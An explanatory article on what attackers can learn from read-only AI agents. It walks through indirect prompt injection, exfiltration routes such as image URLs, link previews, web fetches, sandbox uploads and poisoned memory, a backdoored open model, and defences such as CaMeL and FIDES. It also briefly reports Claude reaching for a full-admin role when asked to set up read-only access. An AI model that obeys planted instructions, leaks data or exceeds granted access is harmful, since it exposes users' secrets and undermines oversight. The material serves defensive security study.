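# What an attacker learns from an AI agent that can only read, not act

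## What is a read-only agent, and what does it still put at risk?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, to carry out a task for a user. A read-only agent can retrieve information but cannot change records, send messages or spend money. Organisations like this design because it limits the damage when the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. For example, an assistant that cannot make payments cannot be tricked into making a fraudulent one. However, an outsider may still be able to learn something from what the agent reads.

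For example, an analyst at an investment fund might have an assistant that can read her mailbox and the fund's holdings (which shares it owns and how many) but cannot send mail or trade. Each morning she asks which overnight messages matter for the fund's largest positions, and the assistant reads both sources and answers in a chat window. This changes neither the mailbox nor the holdings, but the assistant has now read the fund's confidential positions alongside mail from strangers.

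### How an agent works, and how planted text can steer it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents follow a similar one. The software around the model, usually called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for small pieces of text, and passes them to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers. Everything has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one pass.

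For the analyst's assistant, this means a stranger's email lands in the same prompt as her question and the list of holdings. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the analyst had given it. An attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows them is a hijacked agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system. He can send an email, or place text on a web page and wait for an agent to retrieve it.

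A language model may obey orders that arrive in somebody else's mail because it does not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers know how to stop that attack because a database treats commands and data differently, so they can force it to handle the form's contents only as data. A language model instead predicts the next token from all the text so far. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in it to approve the CV, the model receives the request and the hidden instruction as the same kind of text.

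Developers use tags to help modern models separate the user's words from other text, such as a web page that a tool has returned. These tags are the intended defence against prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful attacks to models mistaking low-privilege text for text from a more trusted role, and finds that the degree of confusion predicts whether an injection will work. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that represent instructions and data in one shared space cannot prevent injection perfectly unless something in the architecture enforces a separation.

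Defences against prompt injection can be very good without being perfect. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without one. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and their makers had tuned them against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attackers' success rates against the majority were originally reported as near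 zero. Anyone designing an agent today should therefore assume that it will sometimes obey an attacker, and ask what the attacker would gain.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody alters data or triggers actions without the right to do so. The American standards body NIST has long asked federal agencies to rate the two separately, and its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) uses a law enforcement agency's investigative files as one example. If a clerk secretly photographs such a file, its confidentiality is lost but its integrity is intact, because every word is still correct. A vandal who deletes a page from the file without reading it damages its integrity without revealing its contents to anyone.

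How much each property matters depends on the information. NIST rates the potential harm from disclosing the investigative files as high and from tampering with them as moderate. For a power plant's sensor readings, it rates disclosure as harmless and the potential harm from tampering as high. When one system holds several kinds of information, NIST applies the highest rating for each property to the whole system. By that logic, the analyst's assistant needs protection suited to the fund's positions, even if it mostly reads newsletters.

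Barring an agent from acting protects integrity, but not necessarily confidentiality. Counting how often attackers hijack an agent does not settle whether it keeps secrets, because a hijacked agent may reveal only what an honest request would have revealed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an attacker gets the agent to send it in response to an email that is not a meeting request. The paper does not count this as a leak, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. In the second, the agent can also see a password reset code, and the attacker gets it to include the code, so he learns a secret that no genuine request would have revealed.

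### Three things sold as "read-only"

Vendors and developers use the label for at least three arrangements, which offer different amounts of protection.

**No tools that write.** The developer gives the agent only tools that look things up. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which offer tools and data through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only, and some applications will then run it without asking the user. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed that the mark is only a hint. Nothing enforces it, and a dishonest author could put it on a tool that deletes files. A separate mark indicates whether a tool interacts with anything outside its own environment, so a tool can be correctly marked read-only and still contact a stranger's computer. Only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode offered by GitHub, the code-hosting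 service.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts by hand the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data and 24 write or act on the outside world. The remaining tool reads web pages, but the address it requests can carry data out. Under the paper's read-only policy, its auditing system lets the 44 local reads through unchecked. The paper argues that a lookup planted by an attacker is harmless by itself, and that the system still checks any later step that writes or sends.

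A secret that never leaves the agent's prompt has not leaked, so this common reasoning is partly right. But it holds only if every way out is a tool call that the auditor can see. In the cycle that Bolin describes, the agent's last step is a message to the user, not a tool call. On some systems, that message can contain links or images that reach an outside server.

**Credentials that cannot write.** A credential is the key or token an agent uses to log in to a service. If the fund gives the assistant a credential that permits only viewing, the portfolio system will refuse a trade no matter what the model requests or how the tool is labelled. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task, with a separate check at the system they open. It also warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that can only read today. A view-only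 credential should still block that action, but only if somebody has set its limits correctly. Anthropic describes an incident in which its model Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control and was stopped by an automated check.

A view-only credential gives the strongest protection for integrity of these arrangements. It does much less for confidentiality, because a credential controls only the service that accepts it. The fund's view-only credential doesn't limit what the assistant does with the holdings once it has them, and it doesn't restrict a web tool the assistant uses in the same task.

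**Some agents can write only after a person approves.** They are not strictly read-only, and their safety depends on how carefully that person reads each request. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. But that interest alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the testers and the check.

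Even a careful approver steps in too late to protect a secret. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer files and drafts a reply. A person can hold back the reply, but by then the agent has read the files and could still disclose their contents by another route.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the requested private data and send it somewhere the attacker can see it, a step called exfiltration. His many examples include EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities rather than relying on filters, because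 an attacker can keep trying even if a filter catches 95% of attacks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

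An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's version differs from Willison's trifecta mainly in the words "change state", which extend it to an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files or making a payment. Willison has acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft.

The analyst's assistant has the first two properties, because strangers can write to the mailbox it reads and the holdings are private. Under Willison's rule, it is safe from this kind of theft if it has no way to communicate externally. He counts any web request as communication, including one that loads an image, and any link the user might click, so removing the assistant's ability to send mail is not enough. Under Meta's rule, the assistant may work unsupervised as long as it lacks property C, which Meta also defines broadly. In Meta's example of a travel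 assistant with the first two properties, the developer must stop the agent from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself. An assistant with an unrestricted web tool would therefore fail both tests, even if all its tools are labeled read-only.

The risk from an agent that cannot act therefore depends largely on whether it has an exit, meaning a route by which information can reach an outsider. Calling the agent "read-only" doesn't settle this. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records that Meta's first diagram marked the overlap of any two properties as "Safe", though Meta has since revised it. Meta was more careful in the original text, where it wrote that the rule is not "a finish line". A hijacked agent that satisfies the rule can still, for example, give its user false information.

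### Who might be listening, and what they could learn

Both rules deal with an attacker who plants text. He wants to hijack the agent, and he needs an exit to get anything back.

Another kind of attacker plants nothing and only observes. This might be someone who can see the agent's network traffic, or the operator of a website it visits. Such an attacker relies on side channels, which are by-products of running a system, such as the timing and volume of its traffic. Keeping untrusted mail away from the assistant would satisfy both Willison and Meta, but it would not hinder this attacker, and neither would a model that never fell for an injection.

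Either of them may learn four kinds of information. The most obvious is content, such as the text of the analyst's emails or the number of shares the fund holds. Greshake and colleagues listed credentials, personal information and users' chat sessions among the things an injection might extract.

Strategy is the reasoning behind the holdings, for example that the fund buys after a certain kind of bad news and sells at a certain price. It may not be written down in any one document, but an assistant that has read a year of mail and trades could work it out if asked. An attacker who hijacked the assistant could have it do this for them.

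Intentions are what the user is about to do. If the analyst spends an afternoon asking about one small company, knowing that alone may be worth money to a rival, even if the rival never sees an answer. An observer might also hope to work it out from outside.

Finally, there are facts useful for reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target in order to attack it later. An attacker can make a forged transfer request believable by knowing who approves payments at the fund, which software it runs and when the analyst is on holiday. These facts are hardly secret, and she might mention any of them to a stranger.

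## How does information leave an agent that cannot act?

To read something, an agent has to request it, and the request can carry information to whoever receives it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains this for web addresses. When someone opens a page, their browser sends the site the full address, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If a hijacked agent opens an address that contains the title of a private document, the site's owner can read the title in the log. The user may not notice, because the request might happen in the background, for example when the chat window loads an image.

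Web developers call this kind of request "safe". MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for developers, defines a safe request as one made without asking the server to change anything, although the server can still log it. The word describes integrity, so a "safe" request can still leak a secret.

This problem is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. In one example, the program only reads a file that its owner can write to. The system does not let anyone write to a file while another program is reading it, so the owner can tell when the program has the file open. By opening and closing the file, the program can send the owner a message one bit at a time. Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid the program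 from calling any other program, which he considered "quite impractical". Similarly, an agent that communicates with nothing is of little use, so an agent that cannot act can usually still communicate.

The following are the main exits from agents that people describe as read-only.

| Exit | What carries the information | Who can see it | Permission that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and links in the answer | The address of the image or link | The owner of the server at that address | The chat window may load outside images or preview links |
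| Web fetches, searches and other tools | The address, search terms or other input | The site owner, search provider or tool operator | The agent may use lookup tools without approval |
| Files the agent creates | Images or links inside the file | The owner of an outside server, once someone opens the file | The agent may save files or write to its own user |
| Code run in a sandbox | Data that the code sends over the network | Whoever controls the receiving server or account | The code may connect to some or all websites |
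| Answers that outsiders can read | The text of the answer | Anyone who can question the agent or see its replies | The agent may read more than its audience may |
| Stored memory | Private facts or planted instructions, kept for later | Whoever receives a later answer or request | The agent may save memories without approval |

### Images and links in the answer

Microsoft (2025) describes how attackers exploit chat windows that display images and links from the model's output. Planted instructions get the model to include an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. When the answer appears, the user's browser requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because it needs no click or approval from the victim. A link can contain the same data, but the user has to click it to send the data.

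In some messaging apps, data can leave without the user clicking a link. Slack and Telegram can fetch a linked page to show a preview of it. The security company PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same type of request as a click, so the data has already been sent by the time a user decides not to open a strange link in the agent's answer. Willison (2024) described the same risk in Slack and Discord.

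These exits have been hard to close permanently. OpenAI introduced a check on images in ChatGPT in December 2023 (Willison, 2023). But data could also leave through an image in the answer in SearchLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* dates to June 2026. Many developers let the chat window load images only from a list of approved sites. Salesforce had such a list for its Agentforce assistant, but one domain on it had expired. In September 2025, Willison reported that researchers at Noma Security had registered that domain and received data about sales leads. Salesforce has since corrected the list and restricted the links its agent can generate.

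### Web fetches, searches and other tools

An agent with web access can also leak information through the addresses it visits and the terms it searches for. If the analyst's assistant searches for a small company's name and the word "takeover", the search provider learns what she is interested in, even if nobody has hijacked the assistant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check for private information that is about to reach a third party. In Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, the check covers both searches and page visits.

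Information can also leak through any tool that somebody else operates. When an agent calls a tool, it fills in values called arguments, such as a company name and a date, which the operator can see. *ContextLeak* (2026) notes that a tool typically cannot see the user's prompt or the conversation unless the agent passes them on as arguments. This limits what a dishonest operator learns from an ordinary call, but a hijacked agent can put more information in the arguments than the task needs.

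Even a tool call that contains no private data can leak a little information. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who can see whether the agent has called a certain tool. The planted instructions make the call depend on a secret, so the attacker learns one bit about the secret, a yes or a no. This is an implicit flow, a leak in which the secret is never copied but affects what the program visibly does.

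Information usually gets out because lookups are approved automatically. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn that nobody can judge a tool in isolation. A tool that searches the user's email may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, depending on which other tools the agent has. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so they may end up with a combination that no developer has reviewed.

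Restricting the addresses an agent may visit makes theft harder. Anthropic does not let Claude construct addresses for its web fetch tool, so Claude can open only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. But in July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in this design. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul used a website built for the purpose to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's stored memories. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

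An attacker can also extract data without planting text, by altering an open model and publishing it for others to download, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes. When something triggers the hidden behaviour, the model looks up details such as the user's location and conversation history, and sends them out in what appear to be ordinary retrieval requests. Screening incoming mail for injections would not help against this, but closing the channel through which the data leaves would.

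### Leaks that do not show in the answer

Many safety tests judge an agent by its final answer, but a web request can leak data and leave the answer unchanged. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks by recording network traffic. They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and gave it a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained instructions to send a secret from the agent's prompt to a server the researchers controlled.

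The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, including its title and a description that visitors do not normally see. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. They counted a run as a leak if a request reached their server, regardless of what the agent told the user.

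The agent leaked in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, and in 95% of those cases its answer looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with ordinary pages, so the planted instructions were clearly the cause. When the instructions were to send the whole secret at once, the agent made contact in 238 of 240 runs, compared with 185 of 240 when they were to send it in pieces. Splitting a secret makes the attack less reliable, but each request looks more innocent. The paper's more detailed figures on split secrets need caution because they show private data among the first three requests less often (16%) than in the first request alone (26%), which is impossible under the paper's definition.

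Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. They placed the secret in the prompt, gave the model minimal standing instructions and tested no commercial product. They argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. The test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 suggests otherwise, since no injection succeeded against its Claude models. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often current products leak. The 95% suggests that a tester who reads only the answers will miss many leaks through tools, and this probably applies to other models too.

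In a smaller part of the study, blocking the agent's outgoing requests protected the secret better than telling the agent not to obey web content. In a set-up where the agent leaked the secret in all 30 runs, a standing instruction never to obey web content reduced the rate to 67%. The researchers then removed that instruction and blocked requests to unapproved domains. The agent still tried to send the secret in every run, but every attempt failed. However, the attacker's domain in this test was obviously not on the approved list, and a real attacker might find a way to get the secret out through an approved site.

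Looking only at final answers is also misleading when several agents share a task. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When agents worked together, private information that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memories. Checking only the final answers would have missed a problem in 41.7% of runs. But a message between two of a company's own agents does not let information out unless an outsider can read it, so these figures measure careless handling inside the system more than theft from it.

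### Files the agent creates

An agent that creates a file is not strictly read-only, but a product may allow this without approval if the file stays in the user's own account, because this seems harmless. For the same reason, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026 Willison reported that these emails could contain images from outside websites, so data left when the user opened a message. The data could include download links to the user's stored files, which would let the attacker download them.

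Here the agent wrote only to its own user, and the leak happened later, in the program that displayed the message. A reviewer who checked the recipients would have found nothing wrong. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot products, since patched, that leaked information through a preview of HTML, the code that web pages are written in.

### Code run in a sandbox

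Many agents can write and run short programs, for example to add up a column of figures, usually in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The isolation protects the user's other files and programs, but if the sandbox has a network connection, the code can send out whatever data the agent has put there. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, a tool for reading the calendar and a tool for running code, which made the data theft possible.

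Developers often limit a sandbox to a list of approved websites. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had such a list, which included Anthropic's own service. In January 2026 Willison reported that PromptArmor had got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker-controlled account on that service. The list worked as intended, since the files went only to an approved company, but it didn't restrict which customer's account received them.

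### Answers that outsiders can read

An attacker who can see the agent's answers doesn't need any of these routes, because the agent leaks information by answering. This can happen when a business connects an assistant on its public website to internal documents, or when an employee asks an agent about confidential files in a channel that includes outside contractors.

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how much an attacker can extract through different channels by questioning an agent directly. They built four test systems. Two were agents that drew on a memory of past interactions, one working with medical records and the other using websites. The third answered questions from a small collection of documents. In the fourth, the attacker could see either the arguments the agent passed to a tool or the results that came back. The researchers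 ran each system with five models: MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They sent each model 30 adversarial queries per system and repeated the whole set five times.

For each query, they recorded whether the attacker recovered any of the private items the agent had retrieved, and whether he recovered all of them. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

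| What the attacker saw | At least one item leaked | Every item leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Output based on memory (both systems) | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments passed to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Results returned by a tool | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Private material in the prompt did not always leak in full. When MiniMax-M2.5 retrieved four documents per query instead of two, it leaked something every time, but the share of queries that revealed everything fell from 21% to 6%. The automatic scoring also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 200 outputs by hand and found 12 that gave away private information in different words.

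Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary prompts, which kept the task but removed the explicit requests for private data. The leak rate then fell to between 0% and 7%, depending on the model. DeepSeek, for example, went from leaking almost every time to never leaking. This suggests that the high rates come mostly from deliberate attacks. However, they tested this only on the two tool channels, so the comparison doesn't show how often memory or document systems leak in normal use.

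Some of the other figures also reflect the test more than the models. The memory systems leaked everything with every model in every repetition, which suggests that their design left the model little influence over the result. The document collection held only five documents. Above all, the attacker in this study reads the output himself, so the results are a warning for a public help desk but don't apply to the analyst's assistant as long as only she sees its answers.

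### Stored memory

Many assistants save notes about the user between sessions, such as their job or preferred writing style. A saved note does not reach an outsider by itself, but it can preserve a secret or an attacker's instruction until there is a way to send data out. The first possible leak Lampson lists is a program that collects data and keeps it until its owner next calls it. He concluded that a confined program must not retain any information between calls.

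*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports tests of agents that could save notes after reading planted text. In a later session, the user asked the agent to write a project update and email it to the team. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 together completed 40 of these runs. In 17, the agent had stored a plain instruction to forward information, and 11 of those runs leaked information. In the other 23, it had stored a warning, a request for verification or nothing about the attacker's address, and none leaked. The same models had leaked nothing in earlier tests where the user asked only for a draft.

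The experiment used a single request, which the researchers wrote after seeing the earlier results, and it does not prove that the stored wording caused the leaks. But we would expect this pattern if a planted instruction can stay inactive until the user gives the agent a reason to send something. A strictly read-only agent could not have sent the email, but it could still store the instruction, which would still be there if the agent's owner later gave it permission to send.

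### When there is no exit

Suppose the fund closes all of these routes. The analyst's assistant has no web access or outside tools, runs no code, creates no files and saves no memories. Its answers appear as plain text that only she can see. A stranger's email may still hijack the assistant, but the attacker gets nothing back, so he does not learn what the fund holds or even whether the assistant has read his email. Microsoft does not treat an injection as a vulnerability unless it affects the user's security, and many do not.

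The attacker can still try to mislead the analyst, for example by getting the assistant to leave out an urgent message or report a profit warning that a company never issued. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* gives a harmless example from April 2026, in which an image led Claude to save several false facts about its user, including that he was an astronaut at NASA. Lampson pointed out that a customer who receives wrong output at least has evidence of it, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The analyst can check a suspicious answer against her mailbox.

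A false answer from the agent may also persuade the user to give the information away herself. If the agent tells her that a broker needs the fund's positions confirmed by email, and she replies, the attacker gets the holdings though the agent has sent nothing. What he learns then depends on her judgement rather than on the agent's permissions. Someone who can watch her network traffic may learn something about her work without her help.

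## Do designs that stop hijacked actions also keep secrets?

An agent with no way to send data out can do very little, so researchers have also designed agents that keep their tools but control what passes through them. These designs prevent planted text from determining the agent's actions, and the more elaborate ones can also block a tool call that would copy private data to an outsider. They do less to stop an outsider from working out a secret by watching what the agent does.

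### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software between the two models stores each result under a name, so the privileged model can refer to a result without seeing it.

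Suppose the analyst asks her assistant which companies her overnight mail mentions, and wants the latest news about them. An assistant built this way would take the following steps:

1. The privileged model reads her request and asks the software to fetch the mail.
2. The software stores the mail under a name, such as VAR1, and shows the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a list of the companies in VAR1. The quarantined model reads the mail and writes the list, which the software stores as VAR2.
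4. The privileged model asks for a news search on VAR2. The software fills in the list, runs the search and shows the analyst the results.

An email can still hijack the quarantined model in step 3, but that model cannot call a tool or instruct the privileged model, so the worst it can do is return a false list.

That can be enough to leak a secret. The quarantined model has read all of the analyst's overnight mail. If hijacked, it could put private details on the list, and step 4 would send them to the search provider. The same weakness affects agents that act. Willison reproduces an example in which an agent sends a document to a client, using an email address supplied by the quarantined model. If planted text changes that address, the agent sends the document to the wrong person even though it follows its plan exactly.

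### How CaMeL tracks private data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with information-flow control. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels data by origin and permitted readers and blocks it from going anywhere the labels forbid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version for agents, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret.

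*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Software called the interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model works like a function inside the program, taking in text and returning a value such as a name or a date.

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". In the analyst's case, a policy could deny any web search whose terms come from her mail, because the search provider is not one of the mail's permitted readers. This works even if no model recognises the attack, and it works for lookups as well as payments, which makes it useful for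 agents described as read-only.

### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program first. FIDES hides a tool's result from this model only if the result carries a more restrictive label than the material the model has already read. If the planning model needs information from hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

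When FIDES combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read the fund's holdings, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a research note, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. For origins, the summary's label instead keeps everyone who could have written to either source, because any of them might have influenced the summary.

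Costa and colleagues give two example policies. One allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it rests on trusted data. The other lets a tool call send data only if everyone who can see the destination is allowed to read that data. This second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, though it does not prevent hijacking by itself.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of test tasks described earlier. After removing cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off and none with them switched on. This is strong evidence that the policies stop hijacked actions, but it does not show how much an onlooker could have inferred, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's task.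 Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) later announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers.

Some of FIDES's default settings matter more for keeping secrets than for stopping hijacked actions. FIDES treats the user's request as public unless a developer chooses another label. The policy on readers would therefore allow the takeover search described earlier, even though the search reveals the analyst's interest in the company.

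FIDES also checks tool calls but, by default, not the answer it gives the user, so data could still leak through an image in the answer. Costa and colleagues note that developers can extend the checks to answers.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a similar gap in CaMeL and suggests scanning each answer for suspicious links and hidden instructions. But a scan can stop only the attacks it recognises, and CaMeL's designers wanted to avoid depending on detection.

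### Copying a secret and revealing it

Labels work well when an agent copies a secret from one place to another. They work less well when the secret only affects what the agent does next. Consider this two-line program:

```
if shares_held > 50000:
    look_up("weather in London")
```

The lookup contains no private data, so a check on its arguments would find nothing wrong. But anyone who knows the program and can see whether the lookup happens learns whether the fund holds more than 50,000 shares. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. If the program instead sent the number of shares as its search term, it would copy the secret explicitly, and a label check could block the lookup.

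Noninterference is a stricter standard that rules out both kinds of leak. A system meets it if any two runs that differ only in the secret produce the same outputs visible to an outsider. The two-line program fails because the weather service receives a request with 90,000 shares but not with 10,000. Language models vary their outputs by chance, so for an agent the standard requires each visible output to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

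FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It forbids copying secrets but allows implicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. The analyst's assistant, for example, would have to stop searching the web once it had opened the holdings. They say that under explicit secrecy, an attacker who can see the order of the tool calls may still infer some information from the agent's decisions. Their model excludes timing and the size of network packets.

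### Guarantees that allow for a program stopping

Even systems that guarantee noninterference usually let the secret affect whether a program finishes. For example, a check may stop the program early for some values of the secret. This kind of guarantee, called termination-insensitive, still forbids the secret from affecting the outputs in any other way.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves such a guarantee for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The guarantee covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the researchers checked the proof by computer.

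They also proved a limit on how much information can leak through the exception. If a program fails to finish in 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with another, the two sets of visible results differ by at most the average of those rates, or 3%. On this scale, 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. If the program always finishes, its outputs reveal nothing about the secret.

Garby and colleagues built a working agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Labels alone do little to stop such attacks, because the user wants the agent to act on untrusted text.

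The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off, so an agent can have this guarantee and still be useful. But the tools in this test were simulated inside the program. With real mail and websites, the guarantee would also depend on developers labelling every source correctly and adding a check everywhere data can leave the system.

### How many bits can leak?

When an agent's visible outputs do depend on a secret, a developer can still limit the leak by allowing only a few different outputs. An agent limited to k possible outputs reveals at most log₂ k bits per run, because an outsider who sees the output learns only which of at most k groups the secret falls into.

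For example, suppose an agent handles one message per run and can only mark it "urgent", "today", "this week" or "ignore", and an outsider can see the label. The outsider learns at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits from each label, or 40 bits over 20 runs. Free text can reveal far more, as the following table shows.

| What the outsider sees | Possible outputs | Most bits in one run | Most bits in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
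| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| One of four labels | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| One of four labels, or an error | 5 | 2.3 | 46 |
| 100 tokens of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | about 1,660 | about 33,200 |

Ordinary prose carries much less than this maximum, but a hijacked model does not have to write ordinary prose.

FIDES labels rank answers by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block. For integrity, Garby and colleagues calculate that if an untrusted email determines which of n fixed tags appears on a reply, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits of the reply. The same limit applies to secrets, because one choice among n tags can reveal at most log₂ n bits.

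Repeated runs matter because the limit applies to each run separately. Repeating a question may only produce the same answer, but an attacker who can send a new email every morning may be able to vary the question. A run with four possible labels can reveal up to two bits, so ten runs could in principle reveal the exact size of a holding, if it is a whole number up to about a million. A developer who relies on short outputs therefore also needs to limit the number of runs.

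The calculation also assumes that the outsider sees only the label. If he can measure how long the agent took to choose it, he may learn more. The number of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is, since one bit is enough for a rival who only wants to know whether the fund is about to sell.

Garby and colleagues object to letting short answers through automatically, because nobody can tell on a given run whether a "yes" is harmless or a leak. FIDES's tests did not use this option. In LLMbda, a program must use an explicit command to mark untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every place it does so. Garby and colleagues proved that the command cannot make secret data public.

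### Leaks in CaMeL and their remedies

The CaMeL paper discusses implicit flows. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), a paper on leaks through shared graphics processors, that discussion covers outside requests that depend on a secret, errors that change the agent's later actions, and a timing example that requires a clock. CaMeL has a strict mode for the first two cases. In this mode, whatever the program does under a condition also takes on the labels of the data in that condition. In the two-line program above, the weather lookup would take on the label of the holding, and a policy could block the lookup. CaMeL's interpreter does not give programs a clock, which rules out the timing example, although an outsider can still use his own clock.

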